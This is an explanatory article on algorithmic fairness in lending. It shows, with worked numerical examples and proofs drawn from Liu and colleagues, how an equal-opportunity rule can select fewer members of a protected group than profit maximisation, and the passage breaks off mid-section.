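# How an equal-opportunity rule can select fewer members of a protected group than utility maximisation

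## Selecting people by score, and three rules for where to draw the line

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies how automated or rule-based decisions affect different groups of people. Much of it deals with selection, as when a bank decides who gets a loan or a college decides whom to admit before it knows how each person will turn out. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal criteria to keep these decisions from disadvantaging groups with a history of unjust treatment. One of the best known is the equal-opportunity rule, which requires that people who would succeed if selected have the same chance of selection in every group.

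Lending is the standard example because success has a plain meaning, which is that the borrower repays. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses it throughout, and describes how the same model applies to college admission, where success might mean graduating, and to advertising, where it might mean a favourable response to the advertisement. The model's population consists of group A, the protected group that a fairness rule is supposed to help, and group B, the comparison group.

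### Scores and success probabilities

The bank does not know who will repay, so it uses a score, a single number that summarises income, promptness in paying debts and whatever else the bank has on file. American credit scores run from 300 to 850. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt explain in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive guide from Google, that future repayers and future defaulters usually overlap on the scale, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. Each score still has its own success probability, the chance that a person with that score repays if the bank lends to them. Liu and colleagues write this probability as ρ(x) for a score x.

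A score is calibrated when its stated success probabilities match the success rates that people actually show, in each group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give the formal version, which must hold for every score s and every group a:

P(success | score = s, group = a) = s

If a score is calibrated, about 800 of every 1,000 applicants who score 0.8 should repay, whether they belong to group A or group B. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns against reading the 0.8 as a fact about any one person, since the thousand may contain smaller sets of people who repay much more or much less often. Calibration also makes a group's average score equal to its overall success rate, so adding up its members' scores gives the expected number of successes.

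A credit score between 300 and 850 is not a probability, but if people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, replacing each score with its repayment rate gives a calibrated score. Liu and colleagues assume this condition in their theory, which means that once the score is known, group membership carries no further information about repayment. The assumption is more plausible than it looks. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness requirement, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. (This generally needs data from which the algorithm can work out a person's group, directly or indirectly.) If a rule has odd effects under a calibrated score, they cannot be due to the score understating group A's chances of repaying.

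### The break-even point

A bank earns interest when a borrower repays and can lose the money it lent when a borrower defaults, so one default usually costs more than one repayment brings in. Write u₊ for the gain and u₋ for the loss, as a negative number. The bank's expected utility from lending to a person with score x is then

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

This rises with the success probability, and it crosses zero at one place. Setting it to zero and solving for ρ gives the break-even point, the success probability at which selecting a person brings the bank neither gain nor loss:

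break-even point = size of loss / (gain + size of loss)

In the Google guide, a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so the bank breaks even at a success probability of 700/1,000, or 0.7. Lending to an applicant with a success probability of 0.8 earns the bank 0.8 × $300 − 0.2 × $700 = $100 on average. At 0.6, the bank loses an average of $100.

The calculation depends only on money and the chance of repayment, not on group membership. The same reasoning applies to a college that gains from its graduates and loses scholarship money on its dropouts, though its gains and losses are much harder to quantify.

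### Two ways to count who gets selected

The selection rate is the share of a group that the institution selects. Let π(x) be the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) the probability that the institution selects a person with that score. Under a simple cut-off τ(x) is 1 above the line and 0 below it. Then, summing over all scores,

selection rate = Σ π(x) τ(x)

The true-positive rate counts only some of these people. It is the share of a group's would-be successes whom the institution selects, which in lending means the share of good borrowers who get a loan. A bank cannot count this directly, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A calibrated score fills the gap, since the success probabilities give the number of good borrowers to expect at each score:

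true-positive rate = Σ π(x) ρ(x) τ(x) / Σ π(x) ρ(x)

The top line is the expected successes among those selected, and the bottom line is the group's total expected successes.

In a group of 100 applicants, suppose 50 have a success probability of 0.9 and 50 have one of 0.5. The bank can expect 45 repayers from the first fifty and 25 from the second, 70 in all. With a break-even point of 0.7, it lends only to the first fifty. Its selection rate is 50 per cent and its true-positive rate is 45/70, or about 64 per cent. The true-positive rate is higher because good borrowers are more common among the people the bank selected than in the whole group. The other 25 expected repayers get no loan because the bank can't tell them apart from the 25 expected defaulters with the same score. Lending to everyone would raise both rates to 100 per cent but, at the Google guide's prices, would reduce the bank's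 expected profit from $10,000 to zero.

### The three rules

The utility-maximising rule, which Liu and colleagues call MaxUtil, is to select everyone above the break-even point, whatever their group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that no other rule does better for the institution when no fairness requirement applies. Their case was bail, where "selecting" a defendant means detaining him before trial, the benefit is a violent crime prevented, and c is the cost of a detention in the same units. If p is a defendant's probability of committing a violent crime if released, detaining him adds p − c to the total. One defendant's contribution does not depend on anyone else's, so the best policy is to detain those with p above c and release the rest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this satisfies one important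 understanding of equality, because everyone faces the same standard. But if group A's success probabilities are lower on the whole, a smaller share of A will usually be selected.

(In the Google guide the profit-maximising bank uses two different cut-offs, which looks like a contradiction. The guide's invented score is not calibrated by group, so the same score goes with different odds of repayment among its "blue" and "orange" applicants. Measured in success probability, the profit-maximising bar is the same for both.)

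Under both demographic parity and the equal-opportunity rule, the institution maximises its utility subject to a constraint. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in the two groups, while the equal-opportunity rule requires equal true-positive rates. The maximisation matters as much as the constraint, because many different cut-offs can satisfy either constraint. A bank that lends to nobody meets both, as does a bank that lends to everybody. Each constraint is also met by a range of cut-off pairs between those extremes, with one cut-off for A and one for B, and the bank chooses the most profitable pair. Neither definition specifies which group's cut-off has to move from the break-even point, or in which direction.

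The two constrained rules generally need a different cut-off for each group. When scores are distributed differently in A and B, a common cut-off selects different shares of the two groups, and usually different shares of their good borrowers. Benger and Ligett note the exception, a score that already satisfies the criterion before any cut-off is set. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, confirm that under either constraint an institution does best by setting one cut-off on success probability for each group. In one of their examples, a learning method arrived at group-specific cut-offs without access to the group label, so hiding the label does not reliably prevent them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that separate cut-offs may face legal challenges in lending.

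### Where the equal-opportunity rule came from

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the rule in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* to replace two older ideas. The first was to delete race, sex and similar attributes from the data, which they thought ineffective because other features in combination tend to reveal the deleted ones. The second was demographic parity. They had two objections to it, both building on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors.

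The first complaint was that equal selection rates do not ensure fairness. A bank could pick its borrowers carefully in one group and more or less at random in the other, and still satisfy the rule as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without malice, simply because the bank has little data on the second group. Barocas and his co-authors describe a company that hires this way. The carelessly chosen recruits do worse on average, which gives their group an undeserved bad track record.

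The second complaint was that demographic parity can reduce utility when repayment rates differ between the groups. A bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would violate demographic parity, although it is hard to see whom it would be discriminating against. Hardt (2016) gave a medical example in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a short post announcing the work. Heart failure is substantially more common in men, so a good predictor of it should flag more men.

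Their alternative was to compare like with like. Among people who would repay, the chance of getting a loan should not depend on the group:

P(selected | would repay, group A) = P(selected | would repay, group B)

The perfect predictor always passes this test. The rule applies only to people who would repay; a stricter criterion in the same paper, equalized odds, also covers those who would default. Whether equal true-positive rates are the right requirement has been disputed ever since, but there were good reasons to expect them to help a disadvantaged group.

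One reason to expect equal opportunity to select more of the protected group came from credit data. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and considered a lender that needs an 82 per cent chance of repayment to break even. This corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. With that cut-off for everyone, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default. If a common cut-off misses a larger share of the good borrowers in the protected group, equalising the true-positive rates ought to bring more of them in. The equal-opportunity cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues computed fell between the profit-maximising ones and those of demographic parity, which made the rule look like a moderate version of the same remedy. The lender also kept 92.8 per cent of its maximum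 profit under equal opportunity, against 69.8 per cent under demographic parity.

The other reason concerned incentives. A bank that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to judge a small or unfamiliar group. Its score then predicts repayment poorly for that group, and reliable borrowers whom it cannot tell apart from the rest go without loans. The equal-opportunity rule requires the bank to lend to the same proportion of good borrowers in every group. With a poor score, it can do so only by also lending to more people who will default. The bank bears the resulting losses, which it can reduce by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues described this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker.

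Both reasons apply only if a common cut-off misses a larger share of good borrowers in the protected group than in the other group. This was true in the credit data, but a group can get fewer loans without it being true, which is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues complained in 2018 that the case for such fairness criteria tended to rest on intuition, often with no rigorous argument that they protect the disadvantaged group.

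Their own analysis, now with Hardt as a co-author, proved that the equal-opportunity rule can, contrary to its supporters' expectations, further reduce a protected group's selection rate when that group already has the lower rate under the utility-maximising rule. They traced this to high inequality of scores within the protected group.

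## A worked example with 5,000 loan applicants

Liu and colleagues show this reversal of the rule's expected effect in a miniature example with two scores in each group. In one version, 80 per cent of group A score 5 and the rest score 1, while 90 per cent of group B score 5 and the rest score 3. The lender breaks even at a score of 4. If the chance of repayment is proportional to score, a lender that accepts only applicants who score 5 reaches 95.2 per cent of the applicants in A who would repay and 93.8 per cent of those in B. That gap is too small to show much in whole numbers of people, so the following example, made up for this text, has the same structure but a wider gap.

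### The lender's choice without a constraint

Group A has 1,000 applicants, 400 with a success probability of 0.9 and 600 with a success probability of 0.1. Group B has 4,000 applicants, half at 0.9 and half at 0.5. The scores are calibrated. A repaid loan earns the lender $400 and a default costs it $600, so the lender breaks even at a success probability of 600/1,000, or 0.6. In thousands of dollars, the expected profit on a loan is the success probability minus 0.6, so a loan at 0.9 earns 0.3 on average, a loan at 0.5 loses 0.1, and a loan at 0.1 loses 0.5.

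Under the utility-maximising rule, the lender accepts all applicants with a success probability of 0.9 and no others. It makes 400 loans in group A, a selection rate of 40 per cent, and 2,000 in group B, or 50 per cent, for a total profit of 720. Group A looks disadvantaged by ordinary measures. Its average success probability is 0.42, compared with 0.70 for B, and at any threshold, the share of B above it is at least as large as the share of A.

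The true-positive rates nevertheless favour A:

A: (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 85.7%

B: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 64.3%

A has 420 expected repayers, and the lender rejects 60 of them, a tenth of the 600 applicants it rejects in that group. B has 2,800 expected repayers, and the lender rejects 1,000 of them, because half of the applicants it rejects there would have repaid. An applicant who would repay is much more likely to be refused a loan in B than in A, even though B gets more loans per applicant.

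### Two ways to close the gap

The equal-opportunity rule forbids this difference of 21.4 percentage points, and the lender can remove it from either end.

The lender can lower A's rate to 64.3 per cent by reaching 270 of A's 420 expected repayers instead of 360. Each applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying counts as 0.9 of an expected repayer, so to reach 90 fewer, the lender has to refuse 100 applicants it would otherwise accept. It forgoes 0.3 on each, or 30 in total.

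Or the lender can raise the share of B's expected repayers who receive loans to 85.7 per cent, from 1,800 people to 2,400. The only applicants left in B have a 0.5 probability of repaying, so reaching 600 more repayers takes 1,200 more loans. At a loss of 0.1 per loan, this costs 120.

The lender refuses the hundred applicants from group A. Group A's selection rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent, B's stays at 50, and profit drops from 720 to 690. The lender has no reason to combine the two remedies, because any mixture would cost more than the 30 lost by refusing alone, though less than the 120 lost under the other remedy.

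Loan by loan, the second remedy is actually the cheaper one, since a loan at 0.5 loses only a third of what the lender gives up by refusing someone at 0.9. But it takes twelve times as many loans. B has nearly seven times as many expected repayers as A, so each percentage point of its true-positive rate represents many more people, and each extra loan reaches only half a repayer. (With 1,000 applicants in B instead of 4,000, the two remedies would cost exactly the same.)

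A slightly looser rule reduces the effect but does not reverse it. If a regulator allowed a gap of 10 percentage points, the lender would still refuse about 53 of A's applicants at 0.9.

### A lottery for one group only

The lender now has 300 loans for 400 people in A who all have the same score. It has no basis for choosing among them, so it has to draw lots, and each has a 75 per cent chance of getting a loan. Everyone in B with the same success probability of 0.9 gets one.

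This is the best the lender can do under the constraint. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) proves that the most profitable way to meet such a constraint uses a lottery only for people exactly at their group's cut-off. In this example, all of A's promising applicants are exactly at the cut-off. Lotteries are not peculiar to this example, since *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that randomly adjusting a score is a standard way to equalise error rates.

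The rule equalises the chances of people who would repay only on average. Would-be repayers in A and B each have a 64.3 per cent chance of a loan overall, but the lottery makes an individual's chance depend on group as well as repayment probability. In B, applicants with a 0.9 probability of repaying are certain to get a loan, and those at 0.5 have no chance. In A, applicants at 0.9 have a 75 per cent chance, and those at 0.1 have none. Two applicants whom the lender knows to be equally likely to repay can therefore be treated differently because of their group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) turns this objection into a formal criterion, which a lender violates whenever it randomises with different probabilities in different groups.

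Randomisation also creates a practical problem. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a loan applicant who asks the bank to rerun its randomised model until it approves the loan. If the hundred applicants in A whom the draw had refused all tried a second time, about 75 would be approved, and A's true-positive rate would rise back to 80.4 per cent. To keep to the rule, the lender would have to record whom it had refused and hold them to the first draw.

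The lender doesn't need a lottery if scores are finely graded. Hardt and colleagues showed that it can then satisfy equal opportunity with one fixed cut-off per group. The groups would still be treated unequally, but in a different way: A's cut-off would be above the break-even point, and some applicants in A would be refused loans at scores for which applicants in B would be approved.

### Nobody gains

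About 90 of the hundred people who lose their loans would have repaid. Nobody in B gets a loan in their place, because the lender had no fixed number of loans to make and was already lending to everyone in B it wanted to lend to. The lender's profit falls by 30. The constraint makes nobody better off in access to loans or in profit.

Economists say that such a change violates the Pareto principle, which holds that an arrangement that is better for some and worse for nobody should be preferred. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) proved a related result for a different learning method. Tightening a fairness constraint there can lower the welfare of both groups, so always preferring the "fairer" classifier conflicts with the principle.

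The example is also a case of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-placed group worse off rather than the other better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Once further improvement for Black patients has become too costly, the designers can still equalise the rates by missing more cancers among white patients. The loss there falls on the group that was better off to begin with. The loan example differs because the paper counts a group as disadvantaged if either its selection rate or its true-positive rate is below average. Group A is disadvantaged on selection rate but advantaged on true-positive rate, and the equal-opportunity rule equalises only the true-positive rate.

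For every 100 applicants, the unconstrained lender makes 36 loans in A that will be repaid and 45 in B. But A has the higher true-positive rate, because that rate divides these figures by the number of would-be repayers per 100 applicants, which is 42 in A and 70 in B. Ben-Porat and colleagues treat each fairness rule as a regulator's guess about how much people benefit from a loan. They prove that a rule helps the disadvantaged group whenever the guess is right about which group that is. If every applicant values a loan equally, the disadvantaged group is A, which gets 40 loans per 100 people against 50 in B. The equal-opportunity rule instead treats B as disadvantaged, so the theorem does not guarantee that the rule will help A.

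A different constraint would rule out the refusals. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares "egalitarian" fairness, which shrinks the difference between groups, with "Rawlsian" fairness, which reduces the losses of the worst-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. If loss is measured by refusals of people who would have repaid, a lender following the Rawlsian version would keep A's 400 loans. A would gain nothing at first, because B is the worst-off group by that measure and any additional loans would go to B until it caught up.

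### Demographic parity with the same applicants

Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, has the opposite effect here and increases lending to A. Lowering B's rate from 50 to 40 per cent would mean giving up 400 loans to applicants with a 90 per cent chance of repaying, at a cost of 120. Raising A's rate to 50 per cent takes 100 more loans, all to applicants with a 10 per cent chance of repaying, because no others are left in A. These loans lose 0.5 each, or 50 in total, so the lender chooses this cheaper option.

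| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-maximising | 400 (40%) | 2,000 (50%) | 85.7% | 64.3% | 720 |
| Equal opportunity | 300 (30%) | 2,000 (50%) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 690 |
| Demographic parity | 500 (50%) | 2,000 (50%) | 88.1% | 64.3% | 670 |

Group A gets two-thirds more loans under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. The extra loans may do little good, since about 90 of the 100 additional borrowers will default. Demographic parity also widens the gap in true-positive rates, from 21.4 percentage points under the utility-maximising rule to 23.8. A lender that moved from the utility-maximising rule towards either standard would move away from the other.

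### Changing only the applicants whom the lender refuses

Now suppose that the 600 weaker applicants in A have a success probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, with everything else as before. They remain below the break-even point, so the unconstrained lender still refuses them and accepts 40 per cent of A. But A now has 660 expected repayers and the lender accepts only 360 of them, so A has the lower true-positive rate this time, at 54.5 per cent.

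To match B's 64.3 per cent, the lender needs about 64 more repayers from A, which takes about 129 more loans to applicants with a 0.5 chance of repaying. These loans cost the lender about 13, far less than the 91 it would lose by cutting loans to B instead. Group A's selection rate rises to about 52.9 per cent, higher than B's. This is the result supporters of the equal-opportunity rule expect.

The switch from harm to help happens where the two true-positive rates are equal without any constraint. Writing q for the success probability of the 600, that is where

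360 / (360 + 600q) = 9/14

which gives q = 1/3. The table shows what happens on either side of it.

| Success probability of A's 600 weaker applicants | A's true-positive rate, unconstrained | A's selection rate, unconstrained | A's selection rate, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 25.7% |
| 0.1 | 85.7% | 40% | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.0% | 40% | 34.3% |
| 1/3 | 64.3% | 40% | 40.0% |
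| 0.4 | 60.0% | 40% | 46.4% |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 40% | 52.9% |

The 400 strong applicants and group B are the same in every row, so the differences in A's outcome come entirely from the 600 people whom the lender would refuse anyway. Those among the 600 who would have repaid count in the denominator of A's true-positive rate. The fewer there are, the more A's successes are concentrated in the other 400 (economists plot this kind of inequality as a Lorenz curve), and the better the lender appears to treat A's good borrowers.

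In the first row, none of the 600 would repay, so the unconstrained lender already approves every good borrower in A. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the lender rejects more than a third of these good borrowers.

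## How an institution meets the rule at least cost

In the loan example, the lender compared two ways of closing a gap and chose the cheaper one. Real scores have many levels, so a lender could combine cuts in one group with extra loans in the other in many ways. Liu and colleagues reduce the search to one number, the true-positive rate that both groups must share, and find the rate that earns the institution the most. Their derivation starts with a single group.

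### The cheapest way to reach a given true-positive rate

Suppose a lender must accept a certain share of the applicants in a group who would repay, and can choose whom to accept. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x) and brings in an expected profit of u(x), so the lender earns u(x)/ρ(x) per expected repayer at that score. It does best to accept applicants with the highest ratio first and work down until it meets the target.

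If the ratio rises with the score, the best policy is a cut-off, with a lottery at the cut-off itself if necessary. Liu and colleagues prove this as part of their Proposition 5.2. For the lending utility used so far, the ratio is

u(x)/ρ(x) = gain + size of loss − size of loss / ρ(x)

A lender's profit per expected repayer rises with the success probability whenever a default costs the lender money. If the lender gains $400 from each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, it makes $333 per expected repayer at a success probability of 0.9, but loses $200 at 0.5 and $5,000 at 0.1. To get nine expected repayers, it can make ten loans at 0.9, for an expected profit of $3,000, or eighteen loans at 0.5, for an expected loss of $1,800. The gain per expected success may not rise with the success probability for an institution that values some successes more than others, such as a college that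 gains most when a weakly prepared student graduates.

### One curve for each group

When the lender uses cut-offs, a group's true-positive rate determines its cut-off, selection rate and profit. The highest profit per group member is therefore a function U(t) of the true-positive rate t.

To find its slope, let the lender accept an extra 1 per cent of the group at score x. Profit per member changes by 1 per cent of u(x). The true-positive rate rises by 1 per cent of ρ(x)/m, where m is the group's mean success probability. (It appears because the true-positive rate has the group's total expected successes in its denominator.) Dividing one change by the other gives

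slope of U at cut-off x = u(x) × m / ρ(x)

As the target rises, the cut-off falls, and so does the ratio u(x)/ρ(x). The slope therefore decreases, which makes the curve concave. The curve rises more and more gently to a peak, where the lender accepts everyone above the break-even point and nobody below it, and then falls more and more steeply. Without a constraint, the lender chooses the peak. When there are only a few scores, the curve has straight segments, with a kink wherever the lender has accepted every applicant at one score and moves to the next.

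In the 5,000-applicant example, with slopes in thousands of dollars, group A's slope is 0.3 × 0.42 / 0.9 = 0.14 up to its peak at 85.7 per cent. Beyond the peak it is −2.1, because the remaining applicants each have a 0.1 chance of repaying. Group B's slope is 0.23 up to its peak at 64.3 per cent and −0.14 after that.

Ben-Porat and colleagues obtain the same kind of concave curve for every rule in their family, but they replace the true-positive rate with a group's average benefit per member from loans.

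### Where the two slopes cancel

The equal-opportunity rule puts both groups at the same t. If A makes up a share g_A of the population and B a share g_B, the lender's profit per applicant is g_A U_A(t) + g_B U_B(t). A weighted sum of concave curves is concave, so it has a single peak or, at most, a single flat top. At the peak, a slightly higher t would bring in as much from one group as it costs in the other:

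g_A m_A u(x_A)/ρ(x_A) + g_B m_B u(x_B)/ρ(x_B) = 0

Here x_A and x_B are the two cut-offs. This result is Theorem 6.2 in the paper. If the curves have kinks, the sum may jump over zero, and the optimum is then where the sum changes from positive to negative.

Liu and colleagues state the theorem in terms of A's selection rate, using a transfer function that converts a selection rate for A into the selection rate for B that has the same true-positive rate. In the 5,000-applicant example, it converts 30 per cent into 50 per cent and 40 per cent into 80 per cent. A lender that accepts 40 per cent of A accepts 85.7 per cent of A's good borrowers, and it would have to accept 80 per cent of B to accept the same share of B's good borrowers. If the function always returned the rate it was given, equal opportunity and demographic parity would be the same rule.

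The theorem applies to any selection rate for A, paired with the matching rate for B, and concerns the marginal applicant in each group, the next one the lender would accept or drop. If the weighted sum of slopes is positive at these rates, the best rate for A is higher, and if it is negative, lower.

The sum can only be zero if the two terms have opposite signs or are both zero. So, with finely graded scores, one group's cut-off ends up above the break-even point and the other's below it, unless the true-positive rates were equal to begin with. For the lending utility, a little algebra (not in the paper) shows how far each one moves. Let c be the break-even point, and let s_A and s_B be the two groups' shares of all expected successes. Then

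1/c = s_A/ρ(x_A) + s_B/ρ(x_B)

The break-even point is the harmonic mean of the two cut-offs, weighted by each group's expected successes. Under demographic parity, it is the arithmetic mean, weighted by group size.

In the 5,000-applicant example, A has 13 per cent of the expected repayers and the break-even point is 0.6. If those numbers stayed the same but the scores were finely graded, lowering B's cut-off from 0.6 to just 0.58 would mean raising A's to about 0.78. The cut-off moves further for the group with fewer expected repayers, because distorting decisions about a small group costs the lender little.

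### The condition for the reversal

The result on equal opportunity is Corollary 3.6 in the paper. It assumes that the utility-maximising rule selects a smaller share of A than of B but gives A the higher true-positive rate. The conclusion is

A's selection rate under equal opportunity < under utility maximisation < under demographic parity

The proof of the first inequality starts at A's selection rate under the utility-maximising rule. A's true-positive rate is higher than B's there, so to match it the lender would have to select more of B than it would choose to for B alone. That means accepting people in B below the break-even point, which makes B's slope negative. A's slope is zero because its marginal applicant is at the break-even point. The sum of the two slopes is therefore negative, and by Theorem 6.2 the best selection rate for A is lower than the utility-maximising one.

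The proof of the second inequality is similar but uses selection rates instead of true-positive rates. If the lender accepted the same share of B as of A, it would reject people in B above the break-even point. B's slope is therefore positive at that rate and A's is again zero, so the best common rate is higher than A's current one.

Each half of the proof uses only one of the two assumptions. The argument about equal opportunity does not use the assumption that A has a lower selection rate. That assumption is included to make A look like the group that needs help, so that a further cut in its selection rate counts as a reversal.

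### When "fewer" means only "no more"

The step that sets A's slope to zero is not always valid. The paper's model has a finite list of scores, and the lowest-scoring person the lender accepts in A may be well above the break-even point, as in the 5,000-applicant example (0.9 against 0.6). Turning such people away loses the lender money, so A's slope is positive in that direction, and the weighted sum can have either sign. The proof is sound if A has applicants at practically every level down to the break-even point.

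Under the corollary's assumptions, the equal-opportunity rule may select as many of A as the utility-maximising rule does, but never more. B's curve peaks at a lower true-positive rate than A's. Both curves rise below B's peak and fall above A's, so the best common rate lies at or between the two peaks. Ben-Porat and colleagues use this argument to prove their theorem that the group that was ahead on the measure being equalised ends up "weakly" worse off, which allows for no change.

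For A's selection rate to fall strictly, cutting A slightly has to cost less than the lender saves in B:

g_A m_A u(a)/ρ(a) < g_B m_B |u(b)|/ρ(b)

Here a is the lowest score the lender accepts in A without a constraint, and b is the lowest score it would have to accept in B to match A's true-positive rate. This condition includes the group sizes, which the corollary omits.

The paper's Example C.1, the miniature example described earlier, shows the difference. In A, 80 per cent of people score 5 and the rest score 1. In B, 90 per cent score 5 and the rest score 3. Liu and colleagues require only that the lender's utility be zero at a score of 4. Suppose that utility is the score minus 4, and that the chance of repayment is proportional to the score. The average score is 4.2 in A and 4.8 in B, and these averages can stand in for the mean success probabilities because the constant of proportionality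 cancels. A's slope is then 1 × 4.2/5 = 0.84, and B's slope above its peak is −1 × 4.8/3 = −1.6.

The lender cuts A's selection rate from 80 to 78.75 per cent only if 0.84 g_A is less than 1.6 g_B, so A must be under about 65.6 per cent of the population. If A is larger than that, the lender leaves A's rate at 80 per cent and raises B's from 90 to about 92.4 per cent. The 65.6 per cent limit was calculated for this text, as the paper gives none. The version that Liu and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2018 has the same strict inequality.

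(The example has an adjustable parameter ε, equal to the share of B with the lower score and half the corresponding share of A. The figures above use ε = 0.1. The paper allows any value between 0 and 1/4, and over that range the limit runs from 62.5 to about 71.4 per cent.)

In the 5,000-applicant example, the two slopes are 0.14 and −0.14, so the limit is one half. Group A makes up a fifth of the applicants, which is well within that limit.

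Ben-Porat and colleagues give their own example with two groups of equal size, each made up of three equal parts. The success probabilities of the parts are 1, 0 and 0 in the first group, which gets fewer loans, and 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4 in the second. Without a constraint, the lender accepts a third of the first group, including every good borrower, and two-thirds of the second. Equal opportunity reduces the first group's acceptance rate from 1/3 to 2/7. The paper assumes a break-even point between 5/8 and 3/4, but by the slope condition any break-even point from just above 11/32 up to 3/4 gives the same outcome. At a break-even point of 2/3, the first group could be almost 90 per cent of the population and still lose loans.

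The other half of the corollary has the same gap. To raise A's selection rate, the lender must accept people in A who may be far below the break-even point, so A's slope in that direction can be strongly negative. If A is large, the lender prefers to lower B's rate to A's, and demographic parity then brings A no extra loans. The paper's heading for the corollary, that demographic parity "never loans less", is still accurate in this case. The next table gives the limits for all three examples, also calculated for this text.

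| Example | Equal opportunity selects strictly fewer of A if A's share of the population is below | Demographic parity selects strictly more of A if A's share is below |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 5 and 1 in A, 5 and 3 in B | 65.6% | 25% |
| 5,000 applicants | 50% | 37.5% |
| Groups in three equal parts, break-even point 2/3 | 89.7% | 11.1% |

Protected groups are often minorities, and in all three examples the equal-opportunity rule selects fewer members of a minority group than utility maximisation does. The corollary's claim that demographic parity produces a gain is less robust than its claim that equal opportunity produces a loss. In the paper's own example, A gains nothing from demographic parity once it makes up more than a quarter of the population.

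A small enough group makes nearly the full adjustment, whether the rule raises or lowers its selection rate. If B has the higher true-positive rate without the rule, A's selection rate has to rise or B's has to fall, and the lender makes whichever change reduces its utility less. Liu and colleagues show in Corollary 3.4 that if A is a small enough part of the population, its selection rate rises above any given level below the one that would match B's unconstrained true-positive rate.

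### A fixed number of places

So far the lender could make as many loans as it liked. But a college may have a fixed number of places, and a clinic a fixed number of appointments. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that once these are filled, the institution can select more of one group only by selecting fewer of another.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that, when the number of places is fixed, minimising any standard measure of error is equivalent to maximising the number of successes among the people selected. The sizes of the gain and the loss and the break-even point then no longer matter. An institution under the equal-opportunity rule selects the highest-ranked people within each group and makes the common true-positive rate as high as its places allow.

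In this setting, if selecting the people with the highest success probabilities, whatever their group, gives A the higher true-positive rate, then the equal-opportunity rule always strictly lowers A's selection rate.

1. If A kept all its places or gained some, its true-positive rate would be at least as high as before.
2. B would then have no more places than before, so its true-positive rate would be no higher than before.
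3. A's rate would still be above B's, which the rule forbids, so A must lose places.

The proof does not depend on group sizes or on whether anyone is near a break-even point. Demographic parity also strictly raises A's selection rate here if that rate was the lower one, because the common rate has to equal the overall share of people selected, which is always above A's original rate.

Suppose the lender in the 5,000-applicant example has to make exactly 2,400 loans, the number it would choose anyway. The best allocation without a fairness rule is still 400 loans in A and 2,000 in B. Under equal opportunity, A gets about 308 loans and B about 2,092, and both true-positive rates are 65.9 per cent. Under demographic parity, A gets 480 and B gets 1,920.

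Unlike in the original example, some applicants gain from the equal-opportunity rule here. About 92 applicants in B, each with a 0.5 chance of repaying, get loans that would have gone to applicants in A with a 0.9 chance. The expected number of repayers falls from 2,160 to about 2,123. If 2,400 loans were a maximum rather than a requirement, the lender would not make these 92 loans, since it loses money on them, and would leave 100 loans unused, as before.

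The unconstrained lender could help the worse-off group without taking anything from the other, but this remedy also fails when the number of loans is fixed. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit for enforcing fairness rules, notes that maximising the lowest true-positive rate of any group under a hard limit on selections makes the rates equal. If a lender with 2,400 loans wanted only to raise B's true-positive rate as far as possible without letting A's fall below it, it would end up with the same split of 308 and 2,092.

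When the number of places is fixed, equal opportunity does not always select fewer members of the protected group than utility maximisation. Bachmat and Livni Navon study two groups with the same overall success rate, in which the score identifies more high-probability people in one group than in the other. Selecting on the score alone favours the group that the institution can judge better. Equal opportunity more than corrects this, because the institution must select more people for each success in the group it knows less about. That group therefore has a selection rate at least as high as the other's. In extreme cases, nearly all the places go to a group about which the institution knows almost nothing, and the total number of successes falls sharply.

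A proposed repair changes the denominator of the true-positive rate. It counts only the would-be successes the institution could have reached by offering every place to that group first, rather than all the would-be successes in the group. With two groups, this version provably keeps at least half of the greatest possible number of successes.

For the 2,400 loans, the new denominator reverses the direction of the adjustment. If the lender served A first, it could reach all 420 of A's expected repayers. If it served B first, it could reach only 2,000 of B's 2,800. The original allocation reaches 85.7 per cent of the reachable repayers in A and 90 per cent in B, so A is now behind. By a calculation made for this report, A would get about 462 loans and B about 1,938. As under demographic parity, the extra loans in A would go to people with only a 0.1 chance of repaying.

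### A penalty instead of a strict rule

Institutions may find exact equality unrealistic. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider a soft version, in which the institution maximises its utility minus a penalty that grows with the gap in true-positive rates:

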